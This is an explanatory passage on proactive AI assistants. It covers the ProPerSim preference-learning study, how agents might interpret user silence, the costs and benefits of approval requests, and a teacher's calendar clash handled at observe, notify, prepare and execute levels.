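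If an agent learns from people's reactions, they don't have to predict what help they will want. ProAgent, for example, stores a person's comments as preferences. *ProPerSim* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2025) went further and retrained its assistant's model at the end of every day.

Researchers simulated 32 people with different personalities and habits, each living in a virtual house for 14 days. Every two and a half minutes, the assistant, a version of Llama 3.3 70B, wrote two possible responses to what the person was doing, one of which could be to say nothing. The simulated person gave each response up to four points, one each for suiting their tastes, coming at a good time, not coming too often or too rarely, and being clear, tactful and safe.

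The assistant stored the two responses as a pair and marked the higher-scoring one as preferred. Each night, it trained on 200 pairs drawn at random from all those it had collected, using direct preference optimisation. This method makes a model more likely to give the preferred response and less likely to give the rejected one. Because the preferred response could be silence, the same training could teach the assistant when to stay silent as well as what to suggest.

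After training, the average score of the assistant's suggestions rose from 2.2 to 3.3 out of 4, and their number fell from 24 an hour to about 6. The assistant had only 24 opportunities an hour, so before training it spoke at practically every one. The share of suggestions scoring at least 3 rose from 51% to 72%. These figures imply that poor suggestions fell from about 12 an hour to fewer than 2, while good ones fell from about 12 to 4. The assistant became much less annoying, though six suggestions an hour would still add up to 96 in a 16-hour day.

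It did not learn everyone's preferences equally well. Final scores for the simulated people ranged from 2.5 to 3.8. The person with the lowest score wanted analytical material for debates between 6 and 9 in the morning and more reflective suggestions after 9 at night. Preferences that depend on the time of day like this are harder to learn than a general liking for creative ideas.

A version of the assistant that remembered its earlier suggestions, but not how the person had rated them, did hardly better than one with no memory. This reliance on ratings is a problem outside the simulation, because no real person would provide two ratings every two and a half minutes, or 48 an hour. A real agent gets an occasional tap or complaint, and has to interpret what it means when the person doesn't respond, which is most of the time.

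Suppose an agent sends ten messages. The user marks two as useful, dismisses one and doesn't respond to the other seven. If the agent counts silence as approval, its approval rate is 90%. If it counts silence as rejection, the rate is 20%, and if it counts only the explicit reactions, the rate is 67%. Counting silence as approval is the most dangerous option because the error reinforces itself. The agent sends more messages, the user ignores more of them, and the agent counts those as approved too.

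In the writing study, silence was usually a refusal, because people normally declined an offer by continuing to type. But people may also stay silent after useful help. Someone who reads on a locked phone that their train is ten minutes late has all the help they need and no reason to tap anything. An agent could leave silence out of its training data and occasionally ask whether a recent message was useful, although asking would be another interruption. *ProPerSim* can't show which approach works best, because its simulated people rated everything. Kim and colleagues suggest testing noisy or delayed feedback next.

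### Asking for approval

An agent that misreads a user's silence after a suggestion may send too many messages. If it takes the silence as permission to act, it may cancel a booking or spend money. Dots, Muse and Duet therefore ask for explicit approval before at least some actions, but they differ in how much of the decision they leave to the user.

OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes Custom Rules, which let users set their preferences for what a dot does, and a separate check before the dot acts. A dot also asks for approval before sensitive actions, Keverenge writes in *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* (2026). The definition of "sensitive" matters more as dots gain access to more services. Ortiz reports that since December 2026 they have been able to sign in to websites with ChatGPT's password manager.

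Muse gives users more ways to skip approval requests, such as the "Allow Always" setting that Matt Robb chose. Duet always shows users each message and payment before it goes out. In principle, Duet users therefore spend the most time on approvals, and Muse users are the most likely to approve something without realising it.

A rough calculation shows when checking an agent's actions saves time. Suppose 2% of the actions it proposes are wrong, the user catches 80% of the mistakes by checking, and each mistake would take 30 minutes to fix. Each check then prevents 0.02 × 0.8 × 30 minutes of repair work on average, or about 29 seconds. If reading the request takes 20 seconds, checking saves only about 9 seconds per action.

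If the user gets so many requests that they skim and catch only 30% of the mistakes, the average saving drops to about 11 seconds, so a 20-second check takes more time than it saves. For an action that takes a minute to undo, even careful checking saves only about one second. Frequent requests about trivial actions therefore waste the user's time and make them less careful with the important ones.

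The calculation applies only to actions the user would be willing to delegate, not to something like giving a stranger the user's address.

An agent can make approval less of a burden without dropping it altogether. It can collect small decisions into one daily list, or ask for permission with clear limits, such as to spend up to $20 on printer paper this month. The agent should then use that permission, since needless requests can also reduce the user's trust. It should ask again when an action would have consequences other than those the user had in mind, as in Robb's case.

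### One calendar conflict at four action levels

Suppose a teacher has a dentist's appointment on Thursday at 3 p.m. On Monday morning, his head of department moves a staff meeting to the same time. The dentist charges $40 for canceling with less than 24 hours' notice, so the teacher can move the appointment for free until Wednesday at 3 p.m.

At the *observe* level, the agent reads the invitation, finds the cancellation deadline in the clinic's confirmation email and looks up other free appointments. It does this in the background, without changing anything or drawing his attention. As in HALO, looking things up first also helps the agent decide whether to contact him at all. If he has already declined the meeting, it has no reason to.

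At the *notify* level, the signal and the timing matter most. The agent finds the clash while he is teaching. With a threshold like PRISM's, it would need to be more certain before interrupting a lesson, and waiting does no harm because the deadline is two days away. He has also set a rule that calendar problems go into an after-school summary unless they are urgent. The summary needs one line saying that the two appointments clash and that he can move the dentist without a fee until Wednesday at 3, which he can read without opening anything.

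At the *prepare* level, the agent drafts two messages, one asking the clinic for an appointment on Friday at 4 and one telling the head of department that he can't come to the meeting. Drafting only the first would nudge him towards giving up his existing dentist appointment. The agent doesn't reserve the Friday appointment, because the clinic would then be holding a place he hasn't asked for.

At the *execute* level, the agent shows him the recipient, the full text and the proposed time, and sends the message only after he approves it. His approval covers only that message, so if the clinic replies that Friday is full and offers Monday at 8, the agent has to ask again, because accepting would be a new commitment. But if he has already allowed it to move dental appointments to any free afternoon, it should accept a time that fits and tell him afterwards.

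Suppose he keeps the dentist appointment and sends the message to his head of department. The agent might infer that he always puts his health first, that he dislikes staff meetings, or that Friday was inconvenient. It can't tell from one choice which explanation is right, so it should treat each as a guess. If it stored the first as a firm preference, it might turn down an important meeting next month for a routine check-up.

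If he hasn't responded by Wednesday at noon, the deadline is close enough to justify a reminder on his phone, which is more noticeable than a line in a summary. If he doesn't answer that either, the agent should leave both appointments alone, even though he may have to pay $40, because he may already have settled the matter with his head of department in person.
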